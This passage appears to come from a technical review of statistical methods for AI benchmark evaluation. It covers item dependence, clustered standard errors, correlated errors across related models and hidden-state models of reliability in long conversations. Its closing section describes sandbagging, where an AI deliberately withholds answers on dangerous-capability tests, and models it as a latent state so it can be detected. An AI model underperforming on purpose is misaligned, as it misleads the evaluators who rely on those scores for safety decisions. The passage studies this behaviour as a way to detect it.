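| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 23.4 | 239 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3.6 | 362 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 7.9 | 80 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 10.2 | 82 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 8.3 | 126 |

HellaSwag has more than four times as many items as GSM8K but provides as much information as a smaller number of independent items. For models of a given ability that solve 80% of HellaSwag's items, the standard deviation of scores would be 0.5 percentage points if the items were independent, but it is 2.6 points because they are correlated.

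The conclusion is more reasonable for Li and colleagues' short tests. Their strictest stopping rule uses 41 HellaSwag items on average, for which the factor is only 1.16. For 48 TruthfulQA items it is 1.5, so the true standard error would be about 23% larger than the reported one. These figures assume that the selected items are no more dependent on each other than the rest are. That may be optimistic, because an adaptive test tends to select items with high discrimination, which may have more in common.

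The factors in the table are rough. Fitting ability to a model's answers lowers the average residual correlation. In a one-parameter item response model, the best-fitting ability makes a language model's expected total score equal its observed total, so its residuals sum to zero. Negative correlations between items must then offset any positive ones, and the average stays at about −1/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, however strong the dependence is. Yen gave the same value for independent items, as *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* notes in its check of a questionnaire for chiropractors. An average near zero is therefore weak evidence of local independence.

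Li and colleagues fitted three-parameter curves, which require only a weighted sum of the residuals to be zero, so the average can be positive. The downward bias remains, and correcting for it would add roughly 1 to each factor in the table. They also calibrated the items in separate subsets of 104 to 112, which creates a more serious uncertainty. If their correlations cover only pairs within a subset, the table extrapolates to pairs from different subsets, which may be less dependent. Within a single subset, the factor is between 1.2 and 2.1.

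Q3 also compares different models, so it provides little information about the random variation in one model's answers. Jo and Wilson assume that these random errors are independent across questions, and the best evidence supports this assumption if the evaluator samples each answer separately. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups in independently drawn answers from a single model, but did find them when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt.

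Inferring mastery requires accounting for more than independent random errors, because a lasting trait of a model can affect several of its answers at once. Ali found such a trait, a preference for certain answer letters, in data from 24 models. A model that favours "A" when it doesn't know the answer will do unexpectedly well on questions whose correct option is A. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter. It depended almost entirely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so a single unusual respondent can make many questions look related.

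Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reached a less favourable conclusion than Li and colleagues. They analysed more than 4,000 models on six newer benchmarks and tried six arrangements of latent abilities, including one general ability, one per benchmark, and a general ability plus six specific ones. Dependence between items remained under all six. The arrangements scored between 0.04 and 0.09 on a standard measure of overall misfit, similar to the curves that Li and colleagues fitted. Values below 0.05 count as good, so an arrangement can fit well overall while its items remain dependent. When they shuffled the items between benchmarks at random, the more flexible arrangements still fitted well, so whatever the items share extends across benchmarks.

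### Setting the threshold by simulation

A fixed threshold of 0.20 for residual correlations doesn't account for the number of models tested. With 3,500 independent models, nearly all residual correlations between independent questions would be within 0.05 of zero, so the threshold misses a lot of real dependence. With 48 models, about one in six pairs of independent questions would have a residual correlation more than 0.20 from zero by chance.

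Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, avoid this problem by simulating independent data. Their items are the criteria in a grading rubric, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular risk, and GPT-5.5 judges whether a response meets each one. The respondents are 48 responses by one language model to the same prompt, and the latent variable is the quality of a response. For each prompt, they

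1. fit a two-parameter curve to the 48 responses;
2. compute each pair's residual correlation, estimating quality from the other criteria only;
3. generate ten artificial data sets from the fitted curves, with local independence built in, and repeat both steps on each;
4. flag any real pair whose correlation is further from zero than 95% of the simulated ones.

If the criteria were locally independent, about 5% of pairs would be flagged. The actual share was between 12% and 17%.

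| Data set | Average residual correlation | Average in simulated data | Flagged as positive | Flagged as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.017 | 0.018 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Science | 0.034 | 0.038 | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| RaR Science | 0.068 | 0.108 | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| RubricBench | 0.062 | 0.078 | 5.1% | 7.5% |

The averages would be misleading without the simulations. A value of 0.068 is six times the highest average that Li and colleagues found, but independent data would have given 0.108. The bias is upward here because the quality estimate leaves out the two criteria being compared. Any error in the estimate then shifts both residuals in the same direction, and the shift is larger for shorter rubrics.

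The simulated correlations average above zero, so most pairs flagged by chance should be positive. Most of the pairs flagged beyond chance are therefore probably negative. In a negative pair, a response that meets one criterion is less likely to meet the other than its quality predicts. This would happen if a rubric rewards both brevity and completeness.

Positive dependence is concentrated among pairs of criteria with similar wording. Of the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% were flagged as positively dependent, compared with 10% to 12% in the simulations. Among the least similar pairs, the real and simulated shares were almost the same. Yazdani and colleagues conclude that the dependence is mostly local redundancy and that a single quality score explains 73% to 85% of the association between criteria. Their results support the redundancy explanation for positive dependence, but similar wording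 doesn't account for the pairs with negative dependence.

### Questions that share a passage or a subject

If the evaluator already knows which questions belong together, there is no need to search for dependent pairs. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and some mathematics tests generate many problems from one template. Miller (2024) proposed clustered standard errors for such tests. For *N* questions with scores *y*ᵢ and an average score of *ȳ*, the formula is

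SE² = (1/*N*²) × Σ over clusters [Σ over questions in the cluster (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)]²

The inner sum adds the deviations within a cluster before they are squared, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. Suppose a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a model answers every question correctly on 16 passages and incorrectly on the other four. Its score is 80%. The deviations sum to 5 × 0.2 = 1 for each passage it got right and 5 × (−0.8) = −4 for each one it got wrong. The squares of these sums add up to 80, so the standard error is √80 / 100, or 8.9 percentage points. Treating the 100 answers as independent would give 4.0 points.

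*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to comparisons of more than two models, and the software package *evalci* (2026) provides a clustered bootstrap. But clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. For small evaluations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which every passage has its own success rate.

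Questions can also be dependent within larger groups, such as subjects. MMLU has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, argue that its effective sample size is closer to 57 than to 14,042. The effective sample size depends on what the evaluator estimates. Subject accounts for about 14% of the variation in item difficulty, so if the subjects were equally large, the 14,042 questions would be equivalent to about 400 independent ones for estimating average difficulty. When Paquin and Jain studied how features of a question's text affect its difficulty, clustering by subject typically raised standard errors by a factor of 1.65, which corresponds to about 5,200 independent questions.

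Even the smaller correction changed their conclusions. They tested whether nine text features, such as the density of names, affect difficulty in the same way in science and mathematics as in other subjects. When they treated the questions as independent, the probability of such large differences arising by chance was about 2 in 10²⁵, and the effects of five features differed significantly. A bootstrap that accounted for the grouping of questions by subject raised the probability to 6%, and only the effect of name density still differed significantly.

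Clustering standard errors isn't always appropriate. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues, who argue that the decision depends on how the data were sampled, and that correlation within groups is not enough to justify clustering. The choice of subjects adds uncertainty to a claim about academic knowledge in general, but not to a model's average over these particular 57 subjects.

### How many independent models?

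The rows of a response matrix can be dependent too. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models. These include fine-tuned versions, merges of several models' weights, and compressed copies. Models can also share training data or learn from the outputs of the same teacher model. If a base model gets a question wrong, models derived from it will often get it wrong too.

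Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 leaderboard entries contained 869 distinct models, which came from only 50 combinations of base family and size. The 2,765 models in the MATH analysis by Liu, Xu and Gu came from a similar leaderboard.

The families also differ in ways that a single ability cannot capture. Paquin and Jain found that 43% of MMLU items were noticeably easier or harder for Mixtral models than for Llama models of the same overall ability. The figures for Solar and Yi were 45% and 30%. Models in one family therefore share strengths and weaknesses on particular items.

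If the average residual correlation between models were only 0.02, 1,000 models would give about as much information about an item's difficulty as 48 independent ones. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992, so Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters. But both halves contain the same families, so they also share the families' peculiarities. When Paquin and Jain compared 99 early models with 606 recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.83, below the 0.97 expected from estimation noise alone. Some of the decline may reflect real changes in which items are hard for models. Testing on a family left out of the fitting is a stricter check. When Li and colleagues left out all 321 Mixtral models on ARC, the average error in predicting accuracy rose from 3.2–3.4 percentage points to about 4.5.

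Related models can also create false evidence for guess and slip parameters. By fitting noise, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average. If every model appears twice, the log-likelihood doubles and so does this gain, but the AIC penalty stays at 1 per parameter. With three copies of every model, the average gain would be about 1.5, enough to pass the AIC test. In the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the guess parameters on HarmBench gained 1.1 each, about what useless ones would gain if the models came in identical pairs.

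Q3 has the same weakness. Li and colleagues estimated it for HellaSwag from 3,467 models and found that 1% of item pairs were above 0.20. If those models were only as informative as about 130 independent ones, chance alone would produce that share. But chance would put only about 0.03% of pairs above 0.30, and they found 0.2%, so at least some of the dependence between items appears to be real.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

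Several recent studies report that even models from different companies often get the same questions wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each 70% accurate would have been right 95% of the time.

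*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures are much weaker evidence of dependence between the models than they seem, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters give numbers that are independent of each other and of the outcomes, each with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If half of the events happen, the forecasters' errors still have a correlation of 0.8.

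*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that judge other models' answers. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. Choosing one model per company may therefore do little to make the respondents independent.

Shared origin is only one possible reason for such agreement. Unrelated models would also fail on the same questions if some were much harder than others, and would choose the same wrong option if one were especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting options in its analysis of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would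 agree anyway. However, if all the models make the same mistake, this baseline attributes it to the question.

### The choice of null model

Claiming that two models agree too often requires a null model, which describes how often they would agree if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of null model can determine the result.

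The simplest null model uses only accuracy. If two models are each right 60% of the time, it predicts that both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions and both wrong on 16%, for a total agreement of 52%. Now suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 90% success rate for both models, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. Each model still averages 60%. If their answers are independent given the difficulty, both are right on 45% of questions and both wrong on 25%. They agree on 70% of questions, and the extra 18 points would count as excess agreement under a null model that ignores difficulty.

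Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data, using 72 models' answers to MMLU and 451 models' answers to 11,994 leaderboard questions. Most pairs of models appeared strongly correlated under two null models that do not allow for differences in difficulty, based on Kim and colleagues (2025) and Goel and colleagues (2025). When Jo and colleagues fitted an ability curve with a difficulty for each item, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Estimating the difficulties from the same answers pushes the average correlation between models down, just as fitting abilities does for items, so a small negative value is not evidence that models tend to miss different questions.

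A richer null model can explain any amount of agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of answers, some set of hidden variables makes the answers look independent. In the extreme case, the hidden variable for each question is the list of models that solve it, which leaves nothing to be correlated. When they increased the number of abilities in their fitted model from 1 to 64, the leftover correlations fell towards zero. A leftover correlation of zero therefore doesn't show that the models developed independently, since the extra abilities may represent shared ancestry. With two abilities, the leaderboard models clustered more by contributor than by specialisation in any type of question. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for model architecture.

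The result also depends on which other models are in the data. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the estimated correlations between them were little more than noise. The correlations became clearly positive as models from other companies were added. If every model in a data set fails the same question, the fitted curve attributes the failures to the question's difficulty, so a shared mistake can be detected only when other models answer the question correctly. An evaluator who tests a single family will therefore tend to miss the dependence between its models.

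The purpose of an analysis often determines which null model to use, although Jo and colleagues call the choice subjective. If five models all fail the hard questions, a majority vote among them fails too, whether or not they share a base model. A null model that removes difficulty would therefore make the vote look safer than it is. For estimating abilities, the fitted curve is the null model, and any correlation it leaves between models means that the evaluator has fewer independent respondents than rows of data. Jo and colleagues found that the ranking of model pairs by similarity stayed fairly stable across null models, so an evaluator can still use the correlations to find near-duplicates and drop them before fitting the curves.

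## Many tasks in one conversation

An evaluator who puts ten fraction problems in a single chat adds another kind of dependence. By the tenth problem, the model's input contains the nine earlier problems and its answers to them. A mistake may lead to more mistakes, or the growing text may make every later problem harder. Failures would then come in runs, even if the problems had nothing in common except the skill they test.

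### A hidden state of the conversation

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, describe such runs with a hidden Markov model. In knowledge tracing, the hidden state is whether a student has a skill. Here it is the condition of the conversation, which can improve or worsen after any task. The model has three parts:

- At each task, the conversation is in one of *K* states.
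- A transition matrix *A* gives the probability *A*ₛᵤ that a conversation in state *s* will be in state *u* at the next task.
- Each state *s* has its own success rate *r*ₛ. If a conversation mixes benchmarks, each benchmark has a separate rate in each state.

Given the states, the answers are independent. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks in a good state and 50% in a bad one, with this transition matrix:

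| | Good at the next task | Bad at the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Good now | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Bad now | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the long run, 80% of tasks fall in the good state, so the overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86%.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of *n* successes in a row. Write *R*ₛ(*n*) for this probability when the conversation starts in state *s*. Then

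*R*ₛ(1) = *r*ₛ

*R*ₛ(*n*) = *r*ₛ × Σᵤ *A*ₛᵤ *R*ᵤ(*n* − 1)

The model has to solve the current task and then the remaining *n* − 1 tasks from whichever state comes next. If it starts in the good state, the probability that it solves two tasks in a row is 0.95 × (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50) = 0.88.

| Successes in a row | Starting in the good state | Starting in the bad state | Long-run average | If answers were independent |
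|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

When failures cluster, long runs of success are more likely for the same average success rate, but the average is harder to estimate. Here, a conversation of 100 tasks gives about as much information as 39 independent answers, so the standard error of its score is 5.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the tasks were independent.

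Clustering also changes how strongly the answers support the conclusion that a model has a skill. Suppose a model with the skill behaves as in this example, a model without it guesses correctly 25% of the time in either state, and the evaluator sees six right answers and four wrong ones. If answers are independent and the slip probability is 14%, these results are 2.0 times as likely from a model with the skill as from one without it, whatever their order. Under the two-state model, the ratio is 20 if the four failures come at the end, because a single bad stretch can explain all of them, but only 1.2 if they are at positions 2, 5, 7 and 10. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model has the skill is 0.95 when the failures come at the end and 0.55 when they are spread out.

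Psychometricians use similar models for people, who may switch from solving problems to guessing during a test. Guesses tend to be fast, so response times help reveal the switch. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues inferred the states from right and wrong answers alone, but the length of a language model's reasoning might help as response times do for people.

### Claude and GPT-5.2 in long sessions

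Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were each tested in one conversation for reasoning and another for coding. The reasoning conversation began with yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and continued with reading comprehension questions from RACE-H. The coding conversation began with data science problems from DS-1000 and continued with short Python problems from MBPP. Every earlier prompt and reply stayed in the context.

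To choose the number of states, they fitted the model to the first 70% of each conversation and scored it by the log probability it gave to the results in the last 30%, where closer to zero is better. The table shows how much each conversation's score changed when the model had more than one state, so positive numbers are improvements.

| Conversation | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
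| Claude, reasoning | +0.199 | +0.212 | +0.215 |
| Claude, coding | −1.581 | −1.508 | −1.411 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −0.171 | −0.176 | −0.166 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | +0.229 | +0.270 | +0.292 |

A one-state model, which treats the answers as independent, did best for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning. For the other two conversations, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose three states because a fourth barely improved the score and took 1.78 times as much computation. They published details of the states for Claude's reasoning tasks. The last column below follows from the probability of staying.

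| State | Success rate | Probability of staying | Average length of a stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 45 tasks |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 16 tasks |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 21 tasks |

The states appear to be long stretches of good, very bad and mediocre performance. The three-state model gave a wider range of plausible values for Claude's reliability than a model that assumes answers are independent, and the researchers conclude that assuming independence may make reliability estimates overconfident.

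### Do three states fit better than one?

For Claude's reasoning tasks, going from one state to three improved the log score by only 0.212, from −72.427 to −72.215. The three-state model gave the whole held-out sequence a probability e^0.212 = 1.24 times as high. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the three-state model would now have a probability of 0.55. For GPT-5.2's coding tasks, the held-out sequence was 1.31 times as probable under the three-state model. Each comparison also uses only the end of one conversation. BoolQ came first and made up about 48% of the reasoning tasks, so the held-out last 30% would have contained only RACE-H questions.

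Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used a simulation to show how large the improvement can be when the dependence is real. They generated one set of answers from a hidden Markov model whose states persisted with probability 0.90 and another set independently, then fitted both kinds of model to each set.

| Simulated answers | Fitted model | Error of the estimate | Width of the 95% interval | Log score |
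|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Three states | 0.0006 | 0.162 | −716.73 |
| Dependent | Independent | 0.0075 | 0.024 | −737.65 |
| Independent | Three states | 0.0217 | 0.146 | −718.23 |
| Independent | Independent | 0.0080 | 0.026 | −717.93 |

The best evidence for the method comes from simulated answers. The three-state model improved the log score by 20.9 on dependent answers, a factor of about a billion in probability, and did slightly worse than its rival on independent ones. The log score can therefore detect strong dependence. The simulated scores are about ten times as large as Claude's, so dependence of similar strength in Claude's answers might have improved the score by about 2, but the actual improvement was about 0.2.

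### Why a wide interval is not evidence of dependence

In the simulation, the three-state model's interval was about six times as wide as the competing model's, whether or not the answers were dependent. Sequential dependence can't explain the extra width for the independent answers.

The researchers found the same thing when they shuffled Claude's results on the reasoning tasks and refitted the three-state model. Shuffling breaks any link between one answer and the next, so the interval should have narrowed if dependence had made it wide. Instead, its width rose from 0.218 to 0.228. Shuffling blocks of tasks gave a width of 0.205. The researchers interpret these changes as a sign that order matters for reasoning, but the increase after the full shuffle doesn't fit that explanation.

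They also interpret the stable coding results, with widths between 0.161 and 0.163 in every order, as a sign of weak dependence. But they fitted Claude's coding results with a one-state model, which ignores order, so the small differences in width can only be noise from the fitting algorithm.

The interval is probably wide because the three-state model has to estimate three success rates for each benchmark and nine transition probabilities, infer which state the conversation ended in, and then predict the next task from that uncertain state. The rival model estimates only one average for each benchmark. An evaluator could compare the two intervals fairly by using both models to estimate average success over the same long period.

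Even on the dependent simulated answers, the narrow interval wasn't clearly overconfident. Its estimate was off by 0.0075, so an interval of width 0.024 centred on the estimate would have contained the true value. The three-state model's error was only 0.0006. If its interval was accurate, an error that small would occur about 1% of the time. To find out which intervals are reliable, the researchers would have to simulate many conversations and count how often each interval contains the true value.

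The published estimates for Claude are also hard to reconcile. The transition matrix implies that, in the long run, 50% of tasks fall in state 1, 23% in state 2 and 28% in state 3, for an overall success rate of 69%. Yet the reported reliability for the next task is 89%. If Claude's actual success rate was close to 89%, state 2 could have covered at most about 7% of the tasks. The conversation may have left the bad states too rarely to give good estimates of how long they last. The model also gives a new conversation an equal chance of starting in each of the three states. Claude therefore has only a 59% chance of solving its first reasoning task, even though a new conversation contains no earlier errors or accumulated text.

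### Hard questions can look like a bad state

Within a benchmark, the hidden Markov model assigns the same success rate to every task attempted in the same state. It has no parameter for the difficulty of individual tasks, so it can misclassify a run of hard questions as a bad stretch of conversation. Suppose a test has 40 easy problems followed by 10 hard ones, and a language model attempts each problem in a separate session, solving 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Fitting a hidden Markov model to those results in test order would still produce two persistent states.

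Benchmarks often place related questions together. In the coding conversation, the second task was to count the connected bright regions in an image, and the third was to find the centres of such regions. A model that doesn't know the relevant software functions could fail both, with or without a shared context. Research on software reliability describes a similar cause of clustered failures. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues cite early studies in which the inputs that made a program fail lay close together, so a sequence of similar inputs could produce a series of failures.

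The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and warn against treating it as direct evidence that accumulated context affects reliability in real use. Users change the subject, react to mistakes and choose their next question accordingly, none of which happens in a benchmark. The researchers describe the three states as statistical constructs, not internal states of the language model, and don't regard three as the true number. They assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a conversation, so their statistical model would not fit well if reliability declined steadily as the context grew.

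### When an earlier error causes a later one

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's errors cause it to make more errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a model that started from a wrong total still got credit for adding the new number correctly.

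When the history contained no errors, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which shows an effect of context length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. But as the share of planted errors rose, the large models became less accurate too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the patterns in its context, including mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the effect.

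Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured several parts of a similar task separately. A small Qwen model processed 400 records in one conversation. For each record, it added two numbers, copied a code and wrote how many records it had processed so far. Under normal conditions, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

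Irrelevant text before each record had a similarly uneven effect. It caused counting errors in all 20 runs but had no clear effect on adding the two numbers or copying the code. Unlike those two tasks, which require only the current record, counting depends on the model's previous reply. Errors could plausibly spread through that dependence, but most benchmark questions don't require information from the previous answer.

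Accuracy can fall quickly in long conversations when tasks depend on information from earlier turns. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three models on 100-turn conversations about changing budgets, stocks and schedules, with the difficulty held constant. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. Şenol notes that the summary also shortens the context and removes the model's earlier replies, so the improvement doesn't show what caused the decline.

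Şenol's other experiment isolates the effect of the model's replies somewhat better. The user revealed each of 48 mathematics problems piece by piece, and the model received all the user's messages either with or without its own earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems without its replies and 69% with them. Mistral-7B's score fell from 35% to 6%, often because it kept responding with requests for more information after it had received everything. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

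Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used similar conversations but replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". Across five models and six kinds of task, this raised scores by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original reply's length. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length.

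The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers selected conversations with poor results and each had about six chances to improve. More than half of the replacements changed nothing.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

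Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning from previous turns was no longer in the context, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

That protection does not cover repeated attempts at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models incorrect solutions to the problem they were about to solve and told them to check these drafts first. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points for most models. On difficult problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one incorrect draft reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19% and that of GPT-5 from 88% to 82%. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy.

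In puzzles that involve making 24 from four numbers, solutions written with an incorrect draft in the conversation were also closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without it. So an evaluator who lets a model try again in the same chat should expect the second attempt to depend on the first, whether or not the model reasons.

However, a repeated error need not come from the conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 factual questions that a Qwen model had answered wrongly twice in a row. The model corrected none of its answers when asked again in a fresh chat, and only three when the original chat continued to the tenth turn. These errors seem to come from the questions themselves, as with items that a model fails on nearly every sample.

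### Unrelated questions in the same chat

He, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison to the benchmark conversations in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?*. They gave three Qwen models the same independent problems in fresh sessions and in conversations of four problems each. When the first answer was right, accuracy on the later mathematics problems was 93.4% in conversation and 94.0% in fresh sessions. When the first answer was wrong, it was 60.4% in conversation and 80.1% in fresh sessions.

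The combined figures obscure a large difference between models, so the drop of almost 20 points is weaker evidence that errors cause errors than it seems. The table adds up the published counts for the three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | After a right first answer: fresh | In conversation | After a wrong first answer: fresh | In conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 93.6% | 92.5% | 77.1% | 71.7% |
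| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 93.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 94.5% | 94.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |

The reasoning models lost 27 and 29 points after a wrong first answer, while the model without separate reasoning lost only 5. Sinha and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite. One possible explanation is that the reasoning models sometimes reached the length limit before answering. In those cases, He and colleagues put an empty reply in the conversation, so the drop may have been a reaction to a missing answer rather than a wrong one. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 78% of one set of competition problems in fresh sessions, compared with 93% for the smaller model without separate reasoning, which suggests that unfinished answers were common.

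Qwen3-4B Instruct leaves its full answer in the conversation, so its results are easier to interpret. Its entire loss after wrong first answers came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult problems. On those problems it lost 15 points after a wrong first answer and 11 after a right one, so most of the loss followed any earlier problem, whether or not the model had answered it correctly.

He and colleagues did not assign first answers at random, either. Conversations with a wrong first answer contained many more AIME problems, on which a longer context was harmful anyway. With the same mix of benchmarks, the loss after a right first answer would have been about 3 points instead of 0.5. The difference in mix therefore accounts for only a small part of the 20-point drop.

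On graduate-level science questions, earlier problems helped the two reasoning models. After a wrong first answer, their accuracy was 76% in conversation, compared with 67% in fresh sessions. After a right first answer, it was 79%, compared with 66%. A shared context can thus raise or lower accuracy. *LLM Task Interference* (2024) also found that the task changes that worsened performance differed between models, and that larger models could be affected too.

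### Errors outside the conversation

Agents can leave mistakes in files and databases as well as in their conversation. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. Two other models then continued from each situation with different versions of the history.

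After a truthful note about the error, the models got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a neutral note of the same length. When the researchers instead edited the history to show the correct entry but left the wrong value in the grid, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. An evaluator who resets only the conversation between tasks can therefore leave the tasks dependent on each other. Restoring the files and databases as well removes this source of dependence.

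### Separating the causes

To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator needs answers to the same items in fresh sessions and in continuing conversations, with a new random order for every conversation. Repeating the fresh sessions several times shows how hard each item is for the model. Randomizing the order puts each item early in some conversations and late in others, after different items.

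The evaluator still can't tell from natural errors alone whether one error causes another, because a conversation in a bad state would produce both. The evaluator can find out by replacing some earlier answers with right or wrong ones chosen at random, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

| Possible cause of a run of failures | Fresh sessions, original order | One conversation, random order | Planted errors |
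|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items placed together | The run remains | The run breaks up | No effect |
| Growing context | The run disappears | Success falls with position | No effect |
| Earlier errors | The run disappears | Failures follow failures | Success falls |
| A bad state with another cause | The run disappears | Failures follow failures | No effect |

The first comparison would have been easy to add to the Claude study. Fitting the three-state model to answers from separate conversations, arranged in the original order, would show whether the apparent states still appear without a shared context.

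Planting errors also reduces the number of conversations needed. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems after a right answer and 85% after a wrong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an evaluator needs about 700 conversations with a planted wrong answer and 700 with a planted right one, scoring one later problem in each. If the evaluator relied on natural errors, and these occurred 10% of the time, they would need more than 4,000 conversations in total and still couldn't separate the effect of an earlier error from that of a bad state.

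## When a wrong answer is deliberate

A language model may fail a fraction problem because it is withholding an answer it could have given. AI safety researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. It matters most in tests for dangerous skills, where an evaluator may take a low score as reassurance. A slip-and-guess model cannot account for sandbagging because it treats every error by a capable respondent as an independent accident, whereas a language model that is withholding answers fails many items for the same reason.

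### A third state

Suppose every language model is in one of three states for the whole test:

| State | Has the skill | Chance of a right answer | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and trying | Yes | 1 − *s* | *p*₁ |
| Able but withholding | Yes | *w* | *p*₂ |
| Unable | No | *g* | *p*₃ |

The two-class mixture gains a term. For a given sequence with *k* right answers out of *n*,

P(answers) = *p*₁ (1 − *s*)ᵏ *s*ⁿ⁻ᵏ + *p*₂ *w*ᵏ (1 − *w*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + *p*₃ *g*ᵏ (1 − *g*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

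Local independence now fails if we condition only on whether a model has the skill. Suppose one capable model in ten withholds and gets 25% of its answers right, while the rest have a slip probability of 10%. Across all capable models, the chance of an error on a given problem is 16.5%. Once a model has made one error, its chance of getting another problem wrong is 40%, because the first error makes it more likely that the model is withholding.

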